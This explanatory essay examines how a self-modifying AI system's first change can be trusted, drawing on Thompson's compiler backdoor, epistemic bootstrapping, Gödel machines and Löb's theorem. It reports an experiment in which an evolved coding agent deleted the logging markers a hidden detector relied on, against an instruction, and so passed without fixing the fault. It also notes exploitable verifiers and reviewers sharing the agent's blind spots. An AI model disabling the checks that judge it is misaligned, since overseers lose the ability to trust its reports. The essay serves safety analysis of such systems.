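# Bootstrapping trust in self-building AI: the first change that no later check can verify

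## The problem and the three answers to it

A self-building AI system makes lasting changes to its own code, instructions, tools or underlying model, and the parts it can change include the ones that judge its later changes. Most current examples are coding agents, which run a language model in a loop with tools for reading, writing and running code, and can use those tools on their own source code. The bootstrapping problem arises when such a system starts, because whatever produced its first checks never had to pass them.

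A coding agent works in a repository that holds its own source code. At first, any edit the agent makes to itself takes effect the next time it runs. Change 1 installs an automated reviewer, a script that runs a test suite against each proposed edit, sends the edit to a language model with a page of review instructions, and blocks the edit unless the tests pass and the model approves. Changes 2 to n must all pass review. Most are small, but change 7 replaces the reviewer with a stricter one, so the old reviewer has to approve the new one.

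The reviewer could not have checked change 1 beforehand, because it did not exist until change 1 went in. The owner could run it on change 1 afterwards, but suppose the agent mistakenly made the reviewer skip every file in the folder that holds the review code. The reviewer would then pass its own source without checking it, and would pass change 7 for the same reason. A person reading change 1 before it went in might have caught the mistake, and so might a separate program that shared no code with the reviewer.

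### Gates, seeds and dependence

A gate is a check that a proposed change must pass before the system adopts it. The reviewer is a gate, and it would be sound if it never accepted a bad change. The first change is the earliest one that the system's later checks depend on. In the example, this is change 1.

"First" here refers to the order of dependence, which may differ from the order of dates. Suppose the agent made forty edits before change 1, mostly to its documentation. These edits don't matter if none of the reviewer's verdicts depend on them. But if the twelfth edit rewrote the function that runs tests, and the reviewer calls that function, then the twelfth edit is the first change and the numbering above should start there. This is easy to get wrong in a real repository, where a reviewer may import a lot of code written before it.

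The seed is everything in place before the system's own checks exist: the model weights, the starting code and the acceptance rules, along with the human choices behind them.

A language model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, are the hardest to inspect. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, likens them to a compiler binary because they are opaque and a third party updates them on its own schedule. In the example, the same model may well write change 1 and later act as the judge inside the reviewer.

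The starting code is the agent's loop, tools and prompts, and the environment they run in. People can read this code, and some researchers keep it short. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The agent starts out making one attempt per theorem, with no search or repair, so that any search strategy that appears later must have come from its self-modification. A short program is also quicker to audit.

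Acceptance rules, such as tests, benchmarks, review instructions and thresholds, determine what counts as a good change. The agent often cannot edit these rules, but they can still be flawed. The research agent in *Infinity Machine* (2026) works under grading code that rejects any edit altering a protected file by even one byte. Even so, two of the verifiers the operator had written stayed exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. The title of Roesner and Kohno's *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) recalls Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on a compiler that reinserts its own backdoor. Roesner and Kohno assume a clean starting agent and attack it through the benchmark alone.

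A check is inherited if the thing it evaluates built it or supplied its parts. It is an outside check if its soundness does not depend on the thing it evaluates. The same reviewer can be an inherited check on change 1 and an outside check on change 2, if change 2 only affects the agent's search tool.

A check is less clearly external when the process that wrote the code also wrote the check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that tests written this way carry over the process's assumptions about what the code is for, so they confirm that the program does what the model expected. The same paper cites measurements in which language models scored their own output more favourably than human annotators did. Human supervision is external in this sense, but that alone doesn't make it good. In the one direct measurement that the paper cites, people working with an AI assistant wrote less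 secure code and felt more confident about it.

Proof checking is a cleaner example. The Lean agent may freely rewrite its workflow, tools and proof-writing code, but a fixed runtime re-verifies every proof with its own trusted copy of Lean and disregards the agent's reports about itself.

### The claim, and what it is easy to confuse with

The central claim is that a check cannot verify the first change if the check's soundness depends on that change.

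Evidence vouches for a change only if a bad change would not also have produced it. The reviewer that skips its own folder passes itself, but a reviewer without that mistake presumably would too, so the owner can't tell from a pass which one she has. If the reviewer rejected its own source, however, she would know that something needs looking at.

The claim does not rule out outside checks, however late they come. The owner could hire an auditor at change 300 to read the text of change 1, and her audit would be a valid check if she used her own tools.

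Verification is also hard in general, but that is a separate problem. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. *Grading the Graders* (2026) uses the theorem to rule out a universal end to "trust recursion", the regress in which every judge needs a judge. But this limit applies to change 50 as much as to change 1. Particular chains of checking do end, and the paper lists three endpoints: a small program that settles a question by computation, a definition, and a conventional standard like those used to calibrate instruments. The bootstrapping problem is whether the chain ends at something outside change 1.

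A new reviewer has no track record either, and even five hundred approvals would give it one only if something other than the reviewer established that the approved edits were good. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) illustrates a similar problem. Its agent edits its own weights overnight, then runs the edited copy against the previous night's version on the same tasks with the same random seeds. If the two differ by less than two standard errors, the system reports the difference to the agent as noise. This is a careful way to measure relative improvement, but each version is compared only with its predecessor, in a series that goes back to the agent with its published weights, so a fault that both versions share cancels out of the difference.

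The trouble comes from lacking an outside check, not from having only one attempt. The owner can delete change 1 and ask the agent for ten new versions, but choosing among them still requires a check that none of them supplied. A rocket launch allows only one attempt, but engineers can run any number of outside checks beforehand.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Researchers have built quite a few such systems. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers Gödel Agent, which patches its own code as it runs; the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the record of an agent's whole line of descent to guide its search; and Live-SWE-Agent, which develops its own tools mid-task. Products are starting to do this too. Roesner and Kohno note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes a substantial part of its own later versions, with human review.

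Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe one of these loops in full. The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice and use benchmark scores instead. A run begins with a single agent in an archive. The agent has a frozen language model, a tool for shell commands and a tool for editing files. Then the following repeats:

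1. The outer program picks a parent from the archive. An agent with benchmark score α and n working children gets the weight s/(1 + n), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))). High scorers with few children therefore come up most often, and only agents with a perfect score drop out of the draw.
2. A separate model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and writes up one general improvement in the form of a software issue.
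3. The parent carries out that improvement on its own code. The result is a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, then fifty more if it has shown that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from Python projects, the strongest candidates go on to 200 tasks in total.
5. The outer program adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase. It discards the rest.

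Step 5 can admit a child that scores below its parent, and the ancestry of the best agent on SWE-bench contains two such dips. Zhang and colleagues wanted this because a mediocre agent may have a feature that proves useful later. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 percent. When the original agent made all the modifications, so that improvements in later agents could not affect how modifications were made, the best score reached 39 percent. This suggests that a good part of the gain came from the agents getting better at editing agents.

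The agent may edit its starting Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow, but has no access to the other parts of the seed. The weights are frozen, the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive are fixed, and the scoring runs in the outer program. None of the agent's changes can therefore become the gate for the next one, and it is up to the people who chose the benchmark to say what checked the gate.

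That separation can be incomplete. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix a fault in which the language model wrote out fake tool results without running any tool. The agent's code logged markers at each real tool call, and a detector hidden from the agent looked for those markers in the model's plain text, where they would show that the model was imitating a call. After only two modifications in its line, one descendant reached a perfect score without fixing the fault. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector was outside the agent, but it depended on code that the agent could edit.

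*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also revise and reuse the procedure behind their later updates. It divides an improvement cycle into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation, and a gate belongs to the evaluation stage. Its example is a coding agent that might adopt a standing instruction to run tests before submitting a patch, change the rule that selects its training examples, or change the procedure that revises such rules. Only the last of these counts as recursive self-improvement under the paper's definition, and in all three cases the acceptance criteria come from outside and stay fixed. The agent with the automated reviewer lacks that protection because change 7 rewrites the criteria.

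*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system that comes close, a coding agent that keeps its review logic in the same repository as the rest of its code. A panel of language models reviews each self-edit and can block it. A launcher outside the repository handles startup and the emergency stop. The owner chooses how far self-editing may go. One setting forbids it, another allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and the most permissive allows edits even to protected files if they pass review. Under that setting, the current reviewers can judge changes to the rules for later reviews.

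One deployment of Ouroboros made 1,085 commits to itself in the 161 days up to 6 August 2026, and its reviewers' recent block rate was 63.5 percent. That rate does not measure how many bad edits get through, and Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that language-model reviewers can share the agent's blind spots.

### An agent that implemented itself

Monperrus, a professor of software technology at KTH in Stockholm, tried something smaller and easier to inspect. He prompted a language model to write a specification for a coding agent. It came to 926 words, covering the agent's interface, its handling of conversations and errors, and the loop in which it calls tools. He gave this document to Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, with a one-line instruction to implement it in a single Python file. The result worked without manual edits. He then gave the new agent the same document and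 the same instruction, and it wrote another agent. If s is the specification and F(s, a) is the program that agent a writes from it, then

agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Both programs passed a manual check against the specification. Monperrus concludes that people should maintain and review the specification rather than the code, which is disposable because an agent can regenerate it at any time.

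Monperrus's experiment shows somewhat less than he says it does in *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, a post on his own site. He writes that the sequence of agents "converges immediately", but he ran only two agents in the sequence, and they are equivalent only in that both satisfy the same 926-word specification. They could still differ in anything the specification leaves out, or both get it wrong.

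The evidence of trustworthiness also came from the manual check. Agent₀'s ability to write agent₁ is evidence of competence, but a flawed agent₀ might write a flawed agent₁ just as fluently. Monperrus warns that a compromise in the weights, the model provider's interface or the execution environment could pass undetected into every generation, and his post asks which of the specification, the weights, the first agent or the environment deserves trust. The paper recommends pinning the model version, logging every run, and treating the specification as the one artifact that a human can audit directly. Someone does have to audit the specification, because a language model wrote it too. At 926 words, this takes under five minutes. Attractor, a similar project from the company StrongDM, has a specification of about 34,900 words, which would take roughly three hours at the same pace, and Monperrus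 expects verification to get harder as specifications grow.

### Three answers

One answer is to exempt change 1 on the ground that no gate existed for it to pass. This means accepting it without the evidence that the gate requires from change 2 onwards.

Another answer is to make the residual risk small. This is the probability that a serious flaw remains after people have done everything feasible to find or prevent one. Builders shrink the trusted base, the set of parts that must be correct for any of the system's guarantees to hold, and inspect what is left. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), where AI agents build formally verified checkers, the remaining trusted base consists of kernels, compilers, a few parsers and the specifications.

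The remaining answer is to hold change 1 to the same evidence standard as changes 2 to n. The evidence standard is the strength of evidence a change needs before the system accepts it. For change 1, that evidence would have to come from an outside check. Two principles in *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (2026) fit this view: a program must earn trust through verification, and only then can it pass trust on to the programs that build on it.

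## Why a later check cannot vouch for the first change

A system's later checks depend on its seed as well as on its first change, and the same argument applies to both. For the seed, it runs:

1. A pass is evidence that the seed is sound only if the check would probably have failed a flawed seed.
2. An inherited check may carry the seed's flaw, and may pass the seed because of it.
3. So a pass from an inherited check may be no evidence that the seed is sound.

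This argument is about how much the owner learns when the reviewer examines and approves the code and model that produced it. It doesn't give her a reason to think that her seed is flawed.

### When a pass counts as evidence

According to an old idea in the theory of knowledge, an investigation can't support a claim if it could not have undermined it. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, finds this idea in Karl Popper's demand that theories be falsifiable, and before that in Francis Bacon. He illustrates it with a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to spend the evening describing his conquests. The jester must tell true stories if the rumour is true and make up convincing ones if it is false. The stories the king hears happen to be true, but he learns nothing about the rumour, because he would have heard the same sort of thing either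 way.

Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation and defines it by three conditions. The investigator starts with no justification for believing the claim. She knows that she will not end up with justification for believing the claim is false. She also knows that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for believing it. Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification rules out no-lose investigations, except in a few odd cases such as memory loss.

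The king knows in advance what he will hear, but the owner of the reviewer that skips its own folder thinks it might reject its own source. Titelbaum's definition depends on what the investigator knows beforehand, so it does not strictly cover her. Still, the reviewer's pass gives her no more evidence than the king gets from what he hears, and she is less likely to notice this.

The word "probably" makes premise 1 stricter than necessary. A pass is some evidence whenever a flawed seed is less likely to pass than a sound one. Suppose a check catches only three in ten flawed seeds and never rejects a sound one. Most flawed seeds get past it, yet a pass still lowers a 10 percent chance of a flaw to about 7.2 percent. A shared flaw can weaken this evidence to varying degrees.

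### Thompson's compiler

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) gave the classic demonstration that a flaw can travel from a tool into everything built with it. He described a corrupted compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, which a machine can run. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so they need a binary of an old version to produce a new one.

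Thompson begins with a harmless example, adding the symbol \v to a C compiler that lacks it. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab character. The natural line of source amounts to "translate \v as \v", but the compiler's existing binary rejects that line because it has no entry for \v. So he writes the character's numerical code, 11, compiles once and installs the result. He can then replace the number with the natural line, and the new binary compiles it correctly. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but every later binary gets it from the one before.

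An honest mistake would persist in the same way. If Thompson had typed 12 in that temporary version, every later compiler would have translated \v wrongly, and the 12 would not have appeared in the source.

Thompson then does this on purpose by making two additions to the compiler's source. The first detects the source of the Unix login program and compiles it so that it also accepts a password he has chosen. The second detects the source of the compiler itself and inserts both additions into the resulting binary. This works because a program can contain instructions for reproducing itself, along with any amount of other code. Thompson compiles the altered source with a normal compiler, installs the binary and deletes both additions from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the corrupted compiler produces another corrupted compiler, and the login program keeps its back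 door even though no source file contains any trace of it.

Someone who reads this compiler's source will find nothing wrong, and using the compiler to rebuild itself from that clean source will reproduce the fault. Thompson adds that he could have planted the fault in any program that handles other programs, or even in hardware microcode, and that such bugs get harder to detect at lower levels.

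Ken Thompson concludes in his lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" that you cannot trust code you did not write entirely yourself, however closely you examine the source. The lecture's subtitle suggests that "perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software."

This goes a bit further than the example supports. The attack escapes inspection of the source and any test that runs through the corrupted compiler, but a tool with no connection to that compiler could still detect it. A later technique called diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler to expose this kind of attack. Even a file's size might reveal it. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of informal notes on the lecture, Thompson carried out the attack internally, and someone noticed that the compiler's binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. They rebuilt it from assembly code, accidentally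 removing the back door.

Trust in people is also a kind of outside check, because the compiler has no effect on Thompson's reputation. That trust would help against the back door, but much less against a mistyped 12, which an honest programmer could have left there.

Monperrus compares the model's weights in a coding agent to the compiler binary in Thompson's example. The parallel supports premise 2, but a reviewer can inherit a flaw without anything as clever as Thompson's self-reproducing code. One wrong line in a list of folders to skip is enough, as is a misconception about security when the same model writes and reviews the code.

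### What a pass is worth in numbers

Let p be the chance, before any test, that the seed is flawed, and let m be the chance that a flawed seed passes. Assume that a sound seed always passes. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a flaw after a pass is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If p is 10 percent, 100 out of 1,000 systems have flawed seeds. An outside check that catches 90 percent of flaws passes all 900 sound seeds and 10 flawed ones. So 10 of the 910 seeds that pass are flawed, or about 1.1 percent.

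A check that always shares the flaw passes all 1,000 cases, so the chance of a flaw is still 10 percent after the test.

Now suppose the flaw disables the check half the time, and the check otherwise catches 90 percent as before. Of the 100 flawed seeds, 50 pass because the check is disabled and another 5 pass a working check, so 55 of the 955 seeds that pass are flawed, or about 5.8 percent. The owner gets the same number if she can't tell whether a flaw would disable the reviewer and considers it as likely as not.

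Repeating an outside check makes a missed flaw less likely, provided that each run has its own chance of catching it. A second run lowers the chance that a flaw remains from 1.1 percent to about 0.1 percent. If a flaw can disable the check, though, more runs don't help in the cases where it has done so, and that chance soon stops falling.

| Chance that a flaw disables the check | Chance of a flaw after one pass | After very many passes |
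| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.1% | near 0% |
| 25% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 75% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Real checks also reject some sound seeds. Suppose the reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 900 sound seeds, but a flawed seed always disables the reviewer. Then 855 sound seeds and all 100 flawed ones pass. A seed that passes has a 10.5 percent chance of being flawed, slightly higher than the 10 percent before the test.

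### The fuel gauge and the coloured cards

Philosophers have long argued about a very similar problem, which they call "bootstrapping" or "easy knowledge". Jonathan Vogel gave the standard example as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. In Titelbaum's retelling, a driver called Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but no evidence that it is reliable. One day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the reading matched the tank. She does this day after day, with different readings, and concludes from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable. She has never looked in the tank, yet each step seems justified under reliabilism.

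Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, raises the bootstrapping objection against any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before we have reason to think it reliable. In his example, someone tests his colour vision by looking at coloured cards. The first card looks red, so he concludes that it is red and that his vision worked. After enough cards, he infers that his colour vision is reliable. Cohen points out that the tester knew before seeing any cards that each one would count in his favour.

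It is hard to say which step is wrong. Vogel suggests that we can't use a rule of reasoning to establish its own reliability, which would block the final inference. Cohen replies that this ban, as Vogel words it, also forbids the belief that card 1 is red, since that belief supports the conclusion too. If we weaken the ban to allow that belief, we can use colour vision to establish its own perfect record but not its reliability, which seems arbitrary. Jonathan Weisberg proposes that an intermediate step can't add support for a conclusion that the original premises don't support. Cohen answers that, under this rule, someone could believe that a card looks red and is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its actual colour.

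Other replies require larger concessions. Some philosophers deny that we are always justified in believing what follows from our justified beliefs. James Van Cleve argues that any theory that forbids bootstrapping leads to scepticism, so we may have to accept it. Crispin Wright holds that we are entitled to rely on basic faculties like perception without evidence, though he would not extend this to a fuel gauge. Becker (2013) argues in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge* that the objection depends on too crude a notion of "reliable". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that no solution is completely satisfactory.

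Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that Roxanne goes wrong at the first step, when she believes the gauge. Suppose the gauge has five possible readings. If it gave them at random, it would be right ten days in a row about once in ten million tries. So if Roxanne were entitled to believe all ten readings, she could hardly avoid concluding that the gauge is reliable. She clearly isn't entitled to that conclusion, so she wasn't entitled to believe the readings either. Barnett's rule is that confidence in a source's answer should match the source's expected reliability. If a source answering yes-or-no questions is equally likely to be perfect or guessing, confidence in each answer should normally be 75 percent, and collecting more unconfirmed answers doesn't raise that figure.

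A rule this strict threatens to make us sceptics about our own senses, because we have nothing else to check them with. This is why the debate stays open. The rule is easier to accept for a fuel gauge, because Roxanne can check the gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. An automated reviewer is like the gauge. Its owner can refuse to count five hundred approvals as five hundred correct decisions and still have other ways to find out whether the edits were good.

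### What an inherited check can still do

Running the reviewer on its own source differs from Roxanne's procedure only in that the reviewer might reject the code. A failed self-test can be very informative even when a pass provides almost no information. Suppose a seed has a 10 percent chance of being flawed. Flawed seeds pass 99 percent of the time because the flaw disables the reviewer, and sound seeds always pass. A pass then lowers the chance of a flaw to 9.9 percent, while a failure raises it to 100 percent.

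Barnett shows the same asymmetry on an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. A visitor meets an islander who is equally likely to be either. If the islander says he is a knight, the chance that he is one rises to two thirds. If he instead says that another islander is a knight, and she was also equally likely to be either, the chance that she is one rises to three quarters. His claim about himself is weaker evidence because a fool who is wrong about himself always claims to be a knight. But if he says he is a fool, the visitor can be certain that he is, because a knight would never say so.

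Keith DeRose used a similar point to defend Descartes, who relied on reason to vindicate reason. If a faculty could have exposed its own unreliability and didn't, that counts in its favor. Barnett grants this for sources that err at random but not for sources that are systematically wrong. Suppose the island also has knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and all three types are equally likely. An islander who claims to be a knight then has a two-fifths chance of being a knight, a two-fifths chance of being a knave and a one-fifth chance of being a fool. His expected accuracy is still one half, the same as before he spoke. The reviewer that skips its own folder behaves like a knave when the question is about itself.

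The owner should still run the self-test, because it takes little effort and a rejection shows her where to look. A rejection usually won't prove that there is a flaw. If a flaw disables the check half the time and the check wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound seeds, the chance of a flaw after a rejection is 50 percent, which is high enough to justify an afternoon of reading code.

Another objection is that a check can descend from a flawed seed without sharing its flaw. This is true, but premise 2 is only that the check may share the flaw. The flaw affects the check's verdicts only if the check relies on the faulty part. A bug in the function that runs tests will affect many verdicts, while a bug in how the agent formats dates in its log will probably never affect one. Experiments on tests that models write for their own code give some idea of how often a check relies on the faulty part.

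The owner knows that the reviewer descends from change 1, but she doesn't know what flaw, if any, change 1 contains, so she has to average over flaws that she can't list. She could check the reviewer from outside by putting known mistakes into copies of change 1 and seeing whether the resulting reviewers catch them. The results would change where she falls in the table above. But this test samples only mistakes she has thought of, and the flaw that worries her is presumably not among them.

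Greater skill at finding bugs helps only when the check is working. By change 300 the agent may be far better at finding bugs than anyone was at change 1, so it should recheck the first change, and it may well find something. But if a flaw disables the check half the time, catching all flaws instead of 90 percent of them when the check works only lowers the chance of a flaw after a pass from 5.8 to 5.3 percent. Thompson's source code would look clean even to an expert reader. Similarly, if the agent at change 300 still gets its list of files from the code that leaves out the review folder, it won't inspect that folder, however well it checks the other files.

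The later system can check the first change much better if its improvement came from somewhere else, such as a new model that another developer trained and that runs on separate tools. It is then close to an outside check. But if a flaw turns up at change 300, the owner still has 299 earlier decisions to revisit, because the faulty reviewer approved everything after change 1.

### Replacing the gate

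The problem recurs whenever the system replaces its gate. In the running example, change 7 installs a stricter reviewer, which will judge change 8 and all later changes. Nobody has yet observed how the new reviewer performs, and its approval of change 7 would be weak evidence because change 7 installed it.

This time, though, the old reviewer is an outside check on any mistake that change 7 introduces, because its soundness doesn't depend on that change. If 10 percent of proposed replacements are flawed and the old reviewer catches 90 percent of those, its approval lowers the chance of a flaw to 1.1 percent. Change 1 had no comparable check inside the system. But the old reviewer can only pass on the soundness it has, so a flaw from change 1 can survive the handover.

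The old reviewer can also be a poor judge of the ways in which the new one is supposed to be better. A stricter reviewer should reject some edits that the old one accepts, and the old reviewer has no standard for telling which of those rejections are needed. An old check can even block a correct successor. In Thompson's vertical tab example, the old compiler rejected the new source, so he had to write a temporary version that it would accept. Change 7 may also need a temporary version, which someone should read with particular care because it may leave something behind that no later source code shows.

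Records from before the replacement also become less useful. Pu and colleagues warn that changing the mechanism of improvement may invalidate earlier verification results, and that the safeguards on later updates then need reassessment. They add that if the mechanism also revises the evaluation criteria, a higher score may only reflect a change in what the system measures. Suppose the reviewer blocked 60 percent of edits before change 7 and blocks 30 percent afterwards. The agent may be writing better edits, or the supposedly stricter reviewer may be more lenient.

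Small risks add up over many replacements, and a system like Ouroboros, whose reviewers can approve new rules for later reviews, could go through many. If each replacement has a 1.1 percent chance of letting in a flawed gate, the chance that at least one gets in over twenty replacements is about one in five. Once a flawed gate is in place, the risk rises because that gate judges the next replacement. Requiring a formal proof that each new gate is sound is difficult because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a system can prove about its own proofs.

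The owner can keep the old reviewer for a few weeks and have it judge the same edits as the new one. Where the two disagree, she can read the edit and decide which reviewer was right. She will still miss the edits that both wrongly accept.

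## What a self-modifying system can and cannot prove about its own changes

Running the old and new reviewers side by side tests only the edits that come up. A proof could cover every possible edit, including bad ones that both reviewers would accept. The owner might therefore require the system to prove that each change is an improvement before making it.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that follows this rule. Its starting program, p, has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other generates pairs, each consisting of a replacement program and a proof about it, until it finds a proof of a statement of this form:

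utility of switching to the replacement now > utility of continuing to run p

Utility here is a formula for whatever the designer wants, such as the machine's expected total reward over its remaining life. Once the machine has such a proof, it runs the replacement, which may overwrite any part of p, including the part that searches for proofs.

The right-hand side includes everything p might do later, such as finding a better replacement. The machine therefore switches only if it can prove that switching now beats waiting. The left-hand side includes all the rewrites the replacement will make, so the proof has to cover those too. This is Schmidhuber's answer to people who ask what stops a later rewrite from doing damage.

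A Gödel machine needs the same kind of proof for its first rewrite as for every later one. This requirement is built into the machine's initial program, so that program is the part that goes unchecked.

The axioms, which the designer writes into p, describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, how the environment can behave, what actions cost, which inputs count as reward, what p itself contains and what the overall goal is. The designer also supplies the rules of inference and the routine that recognises a finished proof and hands control to the replacement. Proofs can grow only through a few fixed instructions, which insert an axiom, apply a rule or record what is in memory. Schmidhuber says this makes proof checking trivial because no invalid line can get in, which is right as long as the instructions work properly.

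A mistake in the axioms would not show up in the proofs. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. If the designer typed 30 by mistake, the machine would pursue that input more than it should, and every proof behind its rewrites would still be valid. The machine may change its axioms and even its utility function, but only if it proves that the new ones are better by the standard of the old ones. Schmidhuber argues that this rule stops the machine from adopting a bogus utility function that promises enormous rewards, but it would also tend to stop the machine from correcting the 30.

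The machine also has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof takes too long to find. This doesn't trouble Schmidhuber, who thinks people couldn't do much about such an improvement either. But people often adopt unproved improvements because they do well in tests, and so does the Darwin Gödel Machine. However, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which Schmidhuber co-wrote with Wang, Piękos and others, reports a mismatch between a coding agent's benchmark scores and its potential for further self-improvement.

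### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal theory that can handle ordinary arithmetic. T can express statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a finite string of symbols and a number can encode it. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for those statements P that T itself proves. T therefore cannot prove every statement of this form, even though people who use T presumably believe that whatever it proves is true.

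The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if T proves L, then P". Suppose that T does prove "if T proves P, then P". Then:

1. T can reason that if it proves L, it also proves that it proves L, since anyone can check a proof mechanically. Combining these two gives a proof of P. So if T proves L, T proves P.
2. By the supposition, P is then true. T has now shown that if T proves L, then P.
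3. That statement is L itself. So T has proved L, and can confirm that it has.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves P.

If P is "0 = 1", the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T proves "T does not prove 0 = 1", then T also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff drew a consequence for self-improving agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Agent A takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor, B, which runs on faster hardware but uses the same theory and the same rule. A would like to argue as follows:

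- B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
- If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
- So every action B takes will be safe.

A can establish the opening premise by reading B's code. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" only for actions that T already proves safe. A doesn't know which actions B will take, so it needs that implication for all of them. A therefore can't approve B merely because B uses the same proof system, even though A relies on that system for everything it does. LessWrong's reference entry *Tiling Agents* calls this inability the Löbian obstacle.

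A can get around the obstacle if its successor B uses a weaker theory. If A uses T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, it can approve a B that uses T alone. But B then needs a still weaker theory for its own successor. A designer who stacks a hundred such axioms gets a hundred generations, each able to prove less than its parent, even though the system is supposed to improve.

The Gödel machine seems to face the obstacle too. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if the rewrites they lead to are improvements, and the machine can't prove in general that its own proofs are right. Some of the most obviously useful rewrites may therefore be hard to justify.

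In *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Creighton (2019) interviewed Ramana Kumar, a DeepMind researcher whose team tried to implement a partial solution called model polymorphism. In this approach, an agent proves an action safe for some number of further steps, which the proof system treats as an unknown. The team worked in a toy setting called Botworld, using software that helps people construct formal proofs. Kumar said they had built much of the necessary infrastructure, but he called proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection a massive undertaking. He also thought that logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about themselves, might offer a solution.

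### Successors whose actions nobody can predict

A could avoid the obstacle by working out every action B will take and proving each one safe, but this would defeat the purpose of building B. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study what A can do instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, *New report* (2015), explains that an agent that could predict its successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are, so an agent building smarter successors has to reason about them in more general terms.

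According to Alignment Forum's *Vingean reflection*, the programmers of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, but they understood how it searched through possible games, and this justified their belief that it was playing to win. Similarly, a formal agent A should reason about the actions of its successor B only in general statements. A may try to prove "every action B takes is safe", but should not need to prove "B will do this particular thing, and it is safe".

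Fallenstein and Soares argue that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, doesn't capture this limit, because in its ideal form an agent can do unlimited calculation and A could simply calculate B's actions. Formal proof is a better fit because A can prove something general about B without simulating it. They don't expect real agents to base all their behaviour on proofs, but chose proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning they had.

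The owner is in a similar position at change 7. She can't list the verdicts the new reviewer will give on all later changes, so she needs a general reason to expect good ones.

### Christiano's doubts

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that the obstacle matters much in practice. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. If it considers building a successor, it can estimate the value of having one as it would any other quantity, and a good estimator won't predictably get that wrong. The agent doesn't need a proof that its own reasoning is sound. People don't have one either, and they trust themselves as far as experience has shown they can. Christiano thinks an agent should treat its own judgments much like those of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that might still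 be overturned by something new.

Christiano argues that self-modification needn't involve a long series of rewrites, which some people worry would require near certainty at every step. Ten changes that each raise efficiency by 30 percent multiply it by more than 13, by which time the original work is obsolete. He therefore expects tens of important changes at most, and earlier versions can monitor later ones at work.

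The more changes a system makes, the stricter the standard each one has to meet. An owner who wants to keep the total chance of a serious flaw below 1 percent over ten changes can allow about 0.1 percent per change. This is demanding, but it doesn't obviously require formal proof. With a billion changes, it is hard to see how anything short of formal proof could be enough.

Christiano also considers the objection that if the designers leave out some valid way of reasoning, the first agent might regard it as an error and build successors that reject it too. He answers that an agent interested in accurate predictions will adopt whatever ways of reasoning lead to them. That is plausible where predictions can expose the gap, but it doesn't help with a mistaken goal, because an agent with the wrong goal can still predict accurately.

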